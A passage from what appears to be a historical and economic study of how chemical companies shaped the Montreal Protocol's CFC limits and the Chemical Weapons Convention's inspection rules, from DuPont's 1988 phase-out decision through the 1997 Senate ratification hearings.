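The US government faced a domestic deadline while negotiating the treaty. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA, and a court had ordered the agency to publish a proposed decision on new domestic rules by December 1, 1987. According to White House papers in the Reagan Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), the Clean Air Act set a low threshold for such rules, and an important aim of the treaty was to spare American industry the disadvantage of being the only one bound by them.

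President Reagan's cabinet disagreed about how strict the treaty should be. The Interior Department led the opponents, who wanted little more than a freeze. The president's economic advisers estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 990,000 American deaths from skin cancer among people then alive or born by 2075, and that the benefits would be about 100 times the costs. Files that the National Security Archive (2024) published suggest this estimate swayed some of the doubters. In June the Domestic Policy Council warned Reagan in a memo that without an effective treaty, Congress and the courts might impose cuts on American companies alone. He chose the stricter option for both proposed cuts.

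About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The table compares its schedule with what the main parties had wanted and with the later revisions.

| Who and when | Limit on the main CFCs |
|---|---|
| European producers, January 1987 | A limit on world output, with room for some growth |
| DuPont, 1986 and 1987 | A cap near existing levels, and 20 to 30 years to move to substitutes |
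| EPA, 1986 and 1987 | A phase-out within about 10 years |
| US negotiating aim, November 1986 | A freeze, then cuts of as much as 95 percent |
| Montreal, September 1987 | A freeze at 1986 levels, a 20 percent cut by mid-1994 and a 50 percent cut by mid-1999 |
| London, June 1990 | A phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | A phase-out by 1996 |

The treaty gave DuPont its global cap and a slower pace than the EPA wanted, but it also required cuts the company had not asked for. Developing countries got a ten-year delay, and industrial countries could make some extra CFCs to export to them. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council told the Los Angeles Times that the real reduction would be closer to 35 percent (*46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*).

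Accounts differ on whether DuPont pressed for a stronger treaty in 1987. Smith, who examined the company's CFC strategy in 1998, held that it did. But when governments adopted the treaty, DuPont's spokeswoman Cathy Forte told the Los Angeles Times that the cuts were unnecessary, since there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment." Maxwell and Briscoe also report that DuPont still maintained publicly that the science justified a limit but no immediate reduction. Smith's claim may hold for the treaty's reach, because DuPont wanted its European rivals under the same rule. It is hard to reconcile with DuPont's 1987 statements about the size of the cuts, though it fits the company's behavior from spring 1988 onward.

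American producers had a particular reason to worry about Europe. The treaty measured cuts from 1986 levels, and by then American companies had already given up CFC sprays. European companies could meet much of their target at little cost by giving up sprays too, as the Americans had done in 1978. The Interior Department wanted the negotiators to demand credit for the American ban. Reagan refused because the State Department was convinced the demand would stall the talks.

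The trade rules did more for American companies. Treaty members had to restrict trade with nonmembers in CFCs, and later in products containing them, such as refrigerators. They could also later ban goods made with CFCs, such as circuit boards. A country that stayed out to win business from members would therefore lose access to its best customers, and the loss would grow with every country that joined. Commerce Department officials had doubted that this would work, writing in March 1987 that finding foreign CFC components inside finished goods "borders on the impossible." Members seldom had to try, since every country eventually joined. For poorer countries, the financial aid that governments added in 1990 probably mattered at least as much as the trade rules.

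The treaty also removed, for the time being, the threat to DuPont of a harsher American rule. When the EPA met its court deadline in December 1987, it proposed the treaty's schedule. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reports that the rule would not take effect if ratification was delayed.

### The refusal and the reversal

DuPont had pledged in 1975 to stop making CFCs if the evidence showed harm, and in February 1988 three US senators asked it to do so. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused in a letter of March 4. He repeated the pledge but wrote that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions."

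On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. Earlier models had predicted that such losses were decades away. A few months before the report, aircraft measurements over Antarctica had linked the ozone hole to chlorine. McFarland was the only industry scientist on the panel. He and Steed recommended that DuPont curtail production, senior managers agreed within a week, and on March 24 the company announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

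DuPont gave no timetable at first. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Joseph Glas, who ran the CFC division, later committed the company to an "orderly transition" by the end of the century and urged governments to use the treaty's review process to get there. DuPont was now ahead of its regulator. The head of the EPA did not call on countries to go beyond the protocol to a complete phase-out until September 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

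DuPont's rivals were less impressed. An ICI manager remarked that everyone had known for some time that CFCs would eventually disappear. DuPont's vice president for external affairs had argued internally that if the company did not announce first, a competitor would do so and get the credit. Many of DuPont's customers were alarmed because they owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that ran on CFCs. In August, The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* quoted one industry figure who still hoped governments would leave the treaty at a 50 percent cut.

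### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont has always said that it followed the science. In 2007 testimony, it described the phase-out as a voluntary decision based on the panel's report, and the dates support this. On March 4 the company refused to stop making CFCs, on March 24 it agreed to stop, and the most important event in between was the report's release. A DuPont spokesman told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Managers may not have needed to, because they had worked through the commercial consequences in 1986.

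Science is a weaker explanation for DuPont's support for a limit in 1986. The cause of the Antarctic hole was still in dispute, and DuPont said that an adequate understanding was many years away. In 1980, when the National Academy was predicting a 16 percent loss of ozone, DuPont responded by helping to set up a lobby against regulation. If forecasts had determined the company's position, it would have supported a limit then.

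Fear of an American law fits 1986 much better. Steed and Fay expected such a law, the lawsuit against the EPA made it more likely, and the industry remembered how the spray can ban had cut American sales. The support condition predicts that a company in this position will prefer a treaty. DuPont's request that American rules stay consistent with international ones also supports this explanation. The threat was credible even though many in Reagan's cabinet opposed regulation, because a court had set the deadline and the cabinet could not simply ignore it.

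The same fear cannot fully explain DuPont's 1988 decision to phase out CFCs, because the EPA was then proposing nothing stricter than the treaty. Some members of Congress did want stricter limits, and Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont's managers expected the panel's report to speed up the official timetable. If so, DuPont acted partly in anticipation of a stricter rule.

Profit was another factor. Ordinary CFCs had become a cheap bulk chemical with thin margins. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and only a few companies had the skill and money to make them. At those prices, a company could match its CFC revenue by selling between a fifth and a tenth of the volume. Forte gave a lower range in 1987, two to five times the CFC price, and at twice the price a company would have to sell half the volume. The same revenue would not necessarily bring the same profit,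 because the substitutes were harder to make and each needed a plant costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

Customers would not have paid such prices voluntarily, but under a treaty they would have little choice, and most could afford them. To take an invented example, if the CFC in a $600 refrigerator cost $2, a tenfold increase would add $18, or 3 percent, to the refrigerator's price. Glas said openly that he saw a tremendous market, with $3 billion of CFCs sold worldwide and 70 percent of that about to be "regulated out of existence."

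Maxwell and Briscoe give this motive the most weight. Falkner is more skeptical and regards the treaty as a second-best outcome for producers, who lost an established business and had to spend heavily to replace it. The schedule DuPont preferred suggests that both are partly right. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years, whereas a company with a lucrative substitute ready to sell would have wanted CFCs off the market quickly. DuPont expected to profit from the change, but only if it had time to build the plants. It could also bear the risk, since CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue.

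Patents are the least convincing explanation. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, said in 1990 that chemical companies had backed the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and the companies could sell new, more profitable compounds instead. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had no influence on the decision. They would probably have denied it even if it were true, but the dates support them. Companies had been selling CFCs since around 1930, and American patents then lasted 17 years, so the original ones had expired decades before 1986. New patents on substitutes were valuable, but that is part of the profit motive.

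My reading of the evidence would put it this way if a single ranking were needed: 

the threat of an American law best explains the change in 1986, the panel's report explains the timing in 1988, and the prospect of selling substitutes explains why DuPont found both steps easier than its customers did.

### Did DuPont already have the substitutes?

A popular account holds that DuPont supported the treaty because it had already developed the replacements. Some officials suspected something similar at the time. The EPA was counting on a compound called HFC-134a, and in a March 1987 paper the Commerce Department complained that nobody would name the expected source of this "mysterious substance."

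Chemists had known the likely replacements for decades. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) contain chlorine but do much less damage to ozone than CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), including HFC-134a, contain no chlorine. Companies already made HCFC-22 on a large scale. For most of the other replacements, they still had to find a cheap manufacturing process, test for toxicity and adapt their customers' machines.

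According to Falkner, DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. Forte said in September 1987 that DuPont had spent $15 million looking for alternatives, which conflicts with Falkner's figure for the 1970s unless Forte meant only the more recent work. Either way, most of what DuPont spent after reviving the research came once governments had signed the treaty.

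Dugoua (2023) tested the popular story with patents in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025. She counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned each of 14 potential CFC substitutes. For comparison, she used hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone. Her method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in patents on substitutes after 1987 and subtracts the change for the comparison chemicals over the same years, which removes any general growth in chemical patenting.

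Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 new patents a year, with no upward trend. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more a year than predicted from the comparison chemicals, an increase of almost 400 percent. Many patents mention several substitutes, so Dugoua also compared all 14 as a single group with a weighted mix of the other chemicals, and found a smaller increase of about 135 percent. The number of articles also rose sharply by both methods.

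Patent filings rose gradually from month to month after the treaty was signed, which suggests that companies had not made their discoveries earlier and kept them secret. Dugoua reasons that if they had, they would have rushed to file as soon as the treaty made the discoveries valuable, for fear that a competitor would file first. DuPont and its American rival Allied probably did have a head start, because within weeks of the signing they filed a few patents that other inventors later cited heavily. But most of their patents date from after 1989.

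The study cannot separate the treaty's effect from those of other events affecting CFCs in those years. The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont's announcement came six months after the signing, and the estimates also include the effects of later revisions to the treaty and of American law. A patent from 1989 may also come from work that began in 1986, when DuPont revived its program. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that DuPont already had a finished substitute. It had a list of promising molecules, some experience and a large budget. In March 1988, the Los Angeles Times article *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that 134a still faced at least five years of safety tests, and that a promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. The treaty made it worthwhile for DuPont to bet that it could develop substitutes sooner than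 its competitors.

### How producers and users shaped the revisions

Once the treaty was in place, 13 CFC makers set up joint programs in late 1987 and early 1988 to study the toxicity and environmental effects of the substitutes. Every company needed these results, and sharing them did not reveal how to make the chemicals. The companies still competed fiercely on manufacturing. In 1988 the industry did not expect to produce the substitute 134a commercially before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990.

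Governments depended on companies to tell them how fast they could cut CFCs. Industry experts sat on the UN panel that assessed the technology, which reported in 1989 that countries could cut the main CFCs by more than 95 percent by 2000. Falkner calls this influence "technological power." It was greatest where customers, such as refrigerator and air conditioner makers, relied on the chemical companies for alternatives to CFCs. These makers supported the producers' requests for more time.

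Electronics companies used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards and had insisted that they could not easily replace it. It was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. In 1988 AT&T and a smaller company, Petroferm, announced a cleaner made from natural materials. Other companies turned to water or changed their manufacturing so that the boards needed no cleaning. The *Los Angeles Times* article "AT&T Pledges to Halt CFC Emissions by '94" reports that AT&T promised in 1989 to halve its emissions by 1991 and end them by 1994. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, and DuPont's planned replacement contributed little to the decline. This progress also weakened the case of companies that made methyl chloroform, another solvent, and governments added it to the treaty in 1990 despite the companies' lobbying.

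In Europe, spray can makers abandoned CFCs within a few years and chose hydrocarbons over the HCFCs that chemical companies were offering. Hoechst, the largest German producer, announced in April 1989 that it would stop making CFCs by 1995, five years ahead of DuPont's target. CFCs were only about 0.5 percent of its sales, and Greenpeace was campaigning against the company. Hoechst asked the German government to push for the same schedule across Europe, so that its competitors would have to meet it too.

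By the London meeting of June 1990, the European Community and the United States had reversed positions. The Community wanted to end CFC production by 1997, while the United States and Japan held out for 2000. DuPont doubted it could meet the earlier date. Governments settled on 2000. They also created a fund to help developing countries, which had threatened to stay out of the treaty, but the chemical companies avoided any obligation to license their new technology to those countries.

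The companies' main concern by then was to protect HCFCs. DuPont hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with them. It argued that other substitutes were not ready and that even the possibility of a ban would discourage investment and keep customers on CFCs for longer. This was partly true, but the same argument would rule out regulating any product that a company had just paid to develop. In London, governments agreed only to a voluntary end to HCFCs by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. Congress set binding limits later that year.

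Around 1990, at the urging of environmental groups, Congress also taxed CFCs, which took back part of what producers stood to gain from selling them under the cap. A cap raises the price of a product by making it scarce. Suppose the price of a pound of CFCs rises from 60 cents to $1.60 while the production cost stays at 50 cents. Whoever holds the right to produce that pound earns an extra dollar, much as American oil refiners gained from the import quotas Stigler described. A tax of up to a dollar a pound would take that gain without raising the price further, because the cap has already set the price. Maxwell and Briscoe count the tax among the measures that hurt DuPont's interests, along with the HCFC limits and a faster American phase-out.

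In 1991, DuPont executives took new evidence of ozone loss to the EPA and urged it to speed up the CFC phase-out. Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reports that the company brought its own final date for CFCs forward to 1996. President George H. W. Bush then announced that American production would stop by the end of 1995. Car makers had expected more time, and 140 million cars on American roads still needed CFCs for their air conditioning. The government eventually asked DuPont, which had planned to stop in 1994, to keep producing for another year.

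At Copenhagen in November 1992, governments brought the end of CFC production forward to 1996 with little argument. They argued more about HCFCs, which now came under binding limits. American chemical companies and air conditioner makers lobbied hard, and the US delegation, with French support, won permission to use HCFCs in the cooling systems of large buildings until 2030. HFCs remained outside the treaty because they do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to limit them.

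## Chemical firms help write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1978 to 1993

While DuPont and its rivals were deciding what to do about CFCs, chemical companies were also taking part in talks about chemical weapons, which almost none of them sold. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in January 1993, bans making, stockpiling and using these weapons, and gives countries that own them ten years to destroy them. Unlike the Geneva Protocol, it also lets foreign inspectors enter plants that make pesticides, plastics and ink, and the companies that own such plants helped write the inspection rules.

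### Why the ban reached ordinary factories

Nearly all the ingredients of chemical weapons, called precursors, have peaceful uses. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives the example of thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint pen ink that a chemist can turn into mustard agent in a single step. Companies now make millions of tons a year of phosgene and hydrogen cyanide for industrial use, though armies used both as weapons in the First World War.

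The equipment is ordinary too. A nuclear weapons program needs large, specialized plants, but a government willing to accept corroded reactors and injured workers could make nerve agent in a standard chemical plant. The same reactors might produce the pesticide methyl parathion one month and sarin the next, and satellite images wouldn't show the change.

A ban that covered only weapons factories would have let governments move weapons production into civilian plants. Negotiators therefore had to deal with the chemical industry, which in the United States alone had about 20,000 plants and shipped $292 billion worth of products in 1991.

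### What the companies feared and what they stood to gain

Chemical companies worried most about losing trade secrets. The basic recipes for most bulk chemicals are public, so a company's advantage often lies in details, such as the order in which it feeds a reactor or a catalyst that raises the yield. Companies leave much of this unpatented because an improvement on a known process may not qualify for a patent, and a patent has to describe the invention to everyone, including competitors in countries that enforce patents poorly. A specialty producer that depends on one process could lose its business if an observant inspector learned the details.

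In a 1992 survey, 8 of the 11 American chemical companies that replied reported attempts to steal their information, and six of the incidents had cost a total of $86 million. Companies that had been targeted were probably more likely to reply. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that treaty inspections would add only slightly to the problem, since a competitor could bribe an employee more easily than it could get a spy onto the right inspection team. Khan, who stole centrifuge designs, had also been an insider. Companies also feared that inspections would disrupt their operations, because an inspector could ask for samples from a running production line or ask workers to switch on idle equipment.

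American chemical companies had stopped making chemical weapons by 1978, when the Chemical Manufacturers Association first backed negotiations for a ban, so they had no weapons business to protect. The association, whose roughly 180 members owned more than 90 percent of the country's chemical capacity, was also concerned about its members' reputations. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, had shown that military work could damage a company's reputation, and opposing a ban on poison gas would have looked even worse.

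Its other reason was that it expected governments might agree on a treaty without consulting it, and it preferred to help shape the text. This changes the support condition a little, because the companies feared a badly drafted treaty more than a harsh domestic law. They therefore had good reason to help write the limit even if they would have been content without one.

Exports also mattered to chemical companies. American chemical exports exceeded imports by about $16 billion in 1992, when the country had an overall trade deficit of $96 billion. Since 1985 the Australia Group, a forum of chemical-exporting countries, had coordinated controls on the sale of precursors, and the United States had added its own controls on equipment and technology. Dow complained that these rules made it harder to supply customers and its own foreign subsidiaries. Companies hoped that governments would relax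 the controls among countries that had joined the treaty and were complying with it.

### The trade associations and the Canberra conference

The association took nine years to turn its support into formal policy, which its board adopted in October 1987. It also set up a working group of senior executives from ten large companies, who met regularly with US officials to discuss the unresolved issues.

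Internationally, the main chemical producers had been divided over inspections, and the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reports that secrecy was a central issue in the treaty talks in Geneva. The talks were also stuck on how to separate chemicals that mattered for weapons from those in normal industrial use, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*. To advance the talks, Australia invited governments and companies to a conference in Canberra in September 1989, which drew about 400 delegates. Hawke (1989), the Australian prime minister, counted 65 governments, and the companies present represented about 95 percent of the world's chemical production.

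Trade associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia pledged to work with governments for a global ban on chemical weapons. Tom Reynolds, who led the Australian industry's delegation, called it the first time the world's chemical industry had "ever made a statement on anything." The statement took months of private negotiation. Developing countries, which worried that a ban would hold back their economies, were the last to agree. Iran and Iraq, which had accused each other of using gas in their recent war, supported the statement, while Libya and Syria did not take part.

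The pledge did not commit any company to a particular kind of inspection. The conference was more useful for creating a forum of industry experts who kept meeting with the negotiators in Geneva. Will Carpenter, a former Monsanto executive who chaired the American working group, later claimed its members had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what would make the treaty technically sound.

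Writers disagree about how much this mattered. IDSA (2012), an Indian defense institute, considers support from industry and civil society critical to many countries' decisions to ratify. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, attributes the outcome mainly to political change in the Soviet Union, which had resisted intrusive inspections for decades but accepted mandatory ones in 1987. Without that change, companies would have had no inspection rules to improve. After it, Western governments could no longer blame Moscow for the lack of a treaty, and the companies' agreement removed another reason for delay.

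### Trials at working plants

Diplomats in Geneva could not easily judge what an inspector would need to see, so governments held practice inspections, more than 200 by 1993. The first American trial took place in February 1989 at an Akzo plant in West Virginia that made DMMP, a commercial chemical that could be converted into nerve agent. The company reported spending 100 staff hours and $10,000 on preparation. Industry representatives doubted that this was a good guide to real inspections, which would bring in foreigners and probably follow different procedures.

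In March 1990, the Alcolac plant in Baltimore, which made thiodiglycol, hosted a rehearsal of the full inspection process, with a mock declaration, a first visit, an agreement on how later visits would work, and then a routine inspection. Alcolac installed a locked container for documents that inspectors would need again. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential drawings or operating procedures.

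The third trial, in September 1990 at a Monsanto herbicide plant in Luling, Louisiana, tested a challenge inspection and included an espionage exercise. A Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant joined the inspection team to learn as much as possible about its process. After two and a half days of looking at equipment and reading records, the engineer had learned enough to save a competitor significant time and money. The test was harsher than a real visit would be, since the engineer had no other duties and escorts watched the rest of the team more closely. But it showed that the companies' main fear, that inspections would expose trade secrets, was reasonable, and that access to records needed limits as much as access to equipment.

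### Three schedules and a fourth class of plant

The treaty bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, even if it appears on no list, but inspectors need lists to know where to go. An annex sorts known agents and precursors into three schedules by how easily they can serve as weapons and how widely industry uses them. A fourth class covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, since some of them could switch to making weapons. The table gives the annual production that triggers each duty, with early American estimates from the Office of Technology Assessment.

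| Class | Examples | Declaration above | Inspection above | American plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard agent | 100 grams | 100 grams | A few, mostly for cancer drugs |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, DMMP | 1 kilogram to 1 metric ton, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms to 10 metric tons | 200 to 300 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 metric tons | 200 metric tons | About 1,000 |
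| Other organic chemicals | Ingredients of many plastics, dyes and drugs | 200 metric tons, or 30 of a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 metric tons | At least 10,000 |

A country may keep no more than one metric ton of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for medicine, research and developing defenses against chemical weapons. The Schedule 2 rules apply to producers and to companies that process or consume the chemicals, including makers of cars, electronics and paper. The Schedule 3 rules apply only to producers.

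The industry's main proposal on coverage would have let inspectors into more plants. In June 1991 the Chemical Manufacturers Association and its foreign counterparts urged negotiators to allow random inspections of any plant capable of making chemical weapons or their precursors, whatever it was making at the time. In return they wanted procedures that protected their secrets. Most plants that made the listed chemicals were in Western countries, so inspecting only those plants would have put most of the burden on Western companies and left ordinary plants elsewhere uninspected. The industry's proposal would have spread the burden more evenly among competitors and made cheating harder.

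Negotiators accepted only part of the idea. The US government liked it at first, then realized that the wider definition would open some highly sensitive military sites to routine inspection, and pressed for a narrower one. Some developing countries also wanted to protect their young chemical industries. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), which the chairman of the Geneva talks wrote to explain the final compromises, describes a choice between "deep and narrow" inspections, "broad and shallow" ones, and none beyond Schedule 3. The chairman settled on broad declarations for the fourth class of plant, but put off inspections of those plants until the fourth year after the treaty took effect.

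The treaty also limits how many inspections a country can receive each year for Schedule 3 and the fourth class combined. The limit is three plus 5 percent of the number of sites the country declares, or 20, whichever is lower. The United States has around 11,000 plants in these classes. If each had its own site, the 5 percent formula would allow about 550 inspections, so the cap of 20 applies. If every plant were equally likely to be chosen, each could expect a visit about once every 550 years. At Akzo's figure of $10,000 per visit, that averages about $18 per plant per year. Even if a visit cost 50 times as much, the average would be about $900.

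The cap allows fewer inspections per site in countries with larger industries. A country with 40 declared sites could receive up to five inspections a year, or one for every eight sites. The industry had asked for the burden to be spread more evenly. In this respect the final text did nearly the opposite, but the result benefited the companies that had asked.

### What inspectors may do in a declared plant

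Schedule 2 plants get the closest attention. Inspectors from the treaty's new agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), give 48 hours' notice and may stay for up to 96 hours. They give Schedule 3 plants and those in the fourth class five days' notice and normally stay for one day. No site in these three classes has to accept more than two routine inspections a year.

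During the first visit to a Schedule 2 plant, the OPCW and the government work out a facility agreement, with the owner closely involved. It sets out which areas inspectors may enter, where they may take samples and which records they may read, and it may leave out research laboratories and pilot plants. Nuclear inspections similarly use agreed strategic points. But chemical inspectors also take samples to look for traces of banned agents, which can remain in a valve or a floor after the agent has gone.

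Samples can also reveal a catalyst or by-product that the company wants to hide. At the industry's request, the treaty lets a company ask that all analysis be done on site and show only whether treaty-controlled chemicals are present. A company can also offer samples of what goes into a process and what comes out, rather than of the mixture in between. But the company has no veto. If the on-site results are inconclusive, inspectors may send a sample to an outside laboratory. If they become suspicious, they may ask to go beyond the facility agreement, and a company that refuses must satisfy them another way.

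The industry also wanted to declare its production in broad ranges, because competitors could work out costs and market share from exact figures. Negotiators allowed ranges for Schedule 3 and for the fourth class. Producers of Schedule 2 chemicals must declare actual quantities, because inspectors could not otherwise check whether some of the material had disappeared.

A separate annex to the treaty covers confidential business information. The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), a world body of trade associations, reported in *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention* in 2008 that it had contributed to this annex and had confidence in it. The annex requires the OPCW to request only the minimum information it needs, to classify what companies mark as confidential, and to show it only to staff who need it. Inspectors must keep secrets for five years after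 they leave. Governments can also reject individual inspectors in advance, as they can in nuclear safeguards.

Companies got less of what they wanted on remedies for leaks. They wanted a simple procedure for claiming compensation, but the treaty exempts the OPCW from liability for its staff's breaches of confidentiality. Its director-general can lift an inspector's immunity from prosecution, but this helps only if the inspector is in a country willing to prosecute. Negotiators had some reason to be cautious, because a government with something to hide could intimidate honest inspectors by falsely accusing them of spying.

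### Challenge inspections and managed access

Routine inspections cannot find undeclared plants, so the treaty also allows challenge inspections. Companies got no exemption from these and no right to refuse them. They favored routine inspections partly because they hoped these would make challenge inspections of chemical plants rare. A challenge implies an accusation, and the publicity could harm a company even if inspectors found nothing.

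Governments argued hardest about how much time a challenged country should have to prepare. Some delegations would have allowed only a few hours, others wanted 72 or 144 hours, and there was even talk of six months. On access, some wanted inspectors to go nearly everywhere, while others would have offered only a flight over the most sensitive sites. Under the compromise, an undeclared site may have about five days before it must let inspectors in, and they may then stay for 84 hours. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and only if three quarters of its 41 members vote to do so. The council reserves seats for countries with large chemical industries.

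The inspected side may hide anything unrelated to chemical weapons, under the same kind of managed access that the Additional Protocol later gave nuclear plants. Britain worked out much of the method in practice inspections at military sites. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper 1990), an article by a technical adviser to the British delegation, reports that the first attempts went badly. The hosts granted access only gradually, and when the inspectors finally got into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious.

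So the British tried letting the inspectors choose where to look. At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts offered access to any 20 percent of the bunkers. At a site where Britain designed and made parts for nuclear weapons, they divided a sensitive building into about forty zones, covered secret equipment, and let the inspectors pick up to a fifth of the zones. The inspectors could not work out what the building was for. Cooper argued that because they chose the zones freely, they could still practically rule out chemical weapons anywhere in the building.

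That claim is too strong, because random selection works well against a large stockpile but poorly against a small one. If a cheater had hidden weapons in five of forty zones, inspectors choosing eight at random would have about a 69 percent chance of finding some. If all the weapons were in one zone, the chance would fall to 20 percent, though a government might not want to take even that risk of exposure.

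The final treaty's managed access measures include this random selection and others that the British had described, such as covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers. The treaty also requires a site that withholds full access to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns by other means. The measures suited both armies with secret weapons and companies with secret processes.

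### How much the industry narrowed the inspections

The companies narrowed what inspectors can learn inside a plant, most seriously by restricting sample analysis. The treaty bans all chemical weapons, but an instrument set to report only listed chemicals could miss a new nerve agent. Soviet chemists had already developed such agents, the Novichoks, and the treaty's members did not add them to Schedule 1 until 2019.

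Accounts also differ on what routine inspections are for. ICCA maintains that they were always meant to build confidence and not to detect violations, which it would leave to challenge inspections. The Office of Technology Assessment described them as designed to detect, and so deter, weapons production at declared plants. The chairman of the talks was closer to the industry's view and wanted a system that was "not excessively ambitious in its verification goals." A one-day visit with five days' notice is a reasonable way to build confidence, but a much less reasonable way to detect violations, because a government could use the five days to clean its reactors.

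But governments imposed larger restrictions, including some the industry had not wanted. They rejected the companies' plan to cover every capable plant. They also lengthened the notice for challenge inspections, mainly to protect military and intelligence sites. American negotiators often talked about business secrets, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, national security secrets were a much greater problem. Commercial secrecy was the more respectable objection, as it had been when West Germany complained about industrial espionage in the 1960s.

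The evidence that companies made intrusive inspection workable is strongest for plants that handle Schedule 2 chemicals. Inspectors can spend up to four days in a private plant, take samples and read production records, under terms that governments and companies had tested together. For the fourth class of plant, companies offered more inspection than negotiators accepted, but the offer carried little risk for any single plant because each would seldom have been inspected.

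The companies that helped write the rules were mostly large. They expected the treaty to add little to their costs because they already employed people to file environmental reports. The roughly 230 American firms that made chemicals to order usually had fewer than 100 employees and often could not predict what they would be making the next month. Yet they would have to report changes to their planned production of some chemicals five days in advance. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this kind of uneven burden, but there is little sign that the large companies intended it, since they too were pressing for simpler forms.

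Most small companies had not followed the talks. In early 1993 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency invited 2,400 companies to seminars on their new duties, and 110 attended. Many of the others seemed to be waiting for Congress to pass a law before finding out what the treaty required of them.

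## Chemical firms in the ratification fight and under inspection, 1993 to today

Companies waiting for Congress to act waited more than five years. President George H. W. Bush signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but the Senate did not approve it until April 1997, and Congress did not pass the law applying it to American plants until October 1998. The Senate had come close to voting in September 1996, but the Clinton White House withdrew the treaty after Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, warned senators about "illusory" arms deals.

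Meanwhile, enough other countries had ratified the treaty by early 1997 for it to take effect on April 29, with or without the United States.

### What it would cost to stay out

The convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that have not joined. Three years after it took effect, members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. They may still sell them Schedule 3 chemicals, but only if the buyer's government certifies a peaceful use. These restrictions, like the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, were meant to push reluctant governments into joining. Senator Joseph Biden, who led the treaty's supporters on the Foreign Relations Committee, pointed out that American negotiators had themselves insisted on the restrictions.

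This gave American exporters more reason to support the treaty. If the Senate refused to ratify it, they would lose some foreign customers while their German and Japanese competitors kept theirs.

The best-known estimate of the loss came from the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which said in September 1996 that $600 million a year of American exports was at risk. At hearings recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), chairman Jesse Helms noted that the association had since lowered its upper limit to $227 million. Frederick Webber, the association's president, then corrected the figure to between $500 million and $600 million of imports and exports combined. Helms replied that one pesticide, Amiton, made up more than half of the association's new figure for exports, and that most of it went to countries that had not ratified either and could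 therefore keep buying it. Webber did not have the numbers and promised an analysis, which the committee had still not received when it printed the record.

Even $600 million was only about 1 percent of the industry's $60 billion in annual exports. Webber called it "the tip of the iceberg." Germany had announced new restrictions on trade with nonmembers starting April 29, and he feared customers would begin to see American companies as unreliable suppliers. That fear was reasonable, but nobody had estimated the potential losses.

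### The hearing of April 15, 1997

Webber brought the committee a letter from his board, signed by executives of Dow, DuPont, Exxon Chemical and Monsanto, among others. He argued that the treaty would make other countries destroy their chemical weapons and control exports of the ingredients, as the United States was already doing. He was satisfied that the inspection rules, which companies had helped write and test, protected trade secrets. Helms read him a 1989 statement by Will Carpenter, who had led the industry's working group, that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential." Webber answered that negotiators had since dealt with the problem.

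Kevin Kearns spoke for the United States Business and Industrial Council, which had more than 1,000 member companies, most of them family-owned or closely held. He said a key reason multinationals favored the treaty was that they had the lawyers and staff to absorb the cost of compliance, while small companies did not. Helms quoted former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who had told the committee that big companies' skill in dealing with bureaucracies acts as a barrier to entry for smaller ones. Both arguments reflect the theory of raising rivals' costs, and both came from politicians and business lobbyists who wanted to defeat the treaty.

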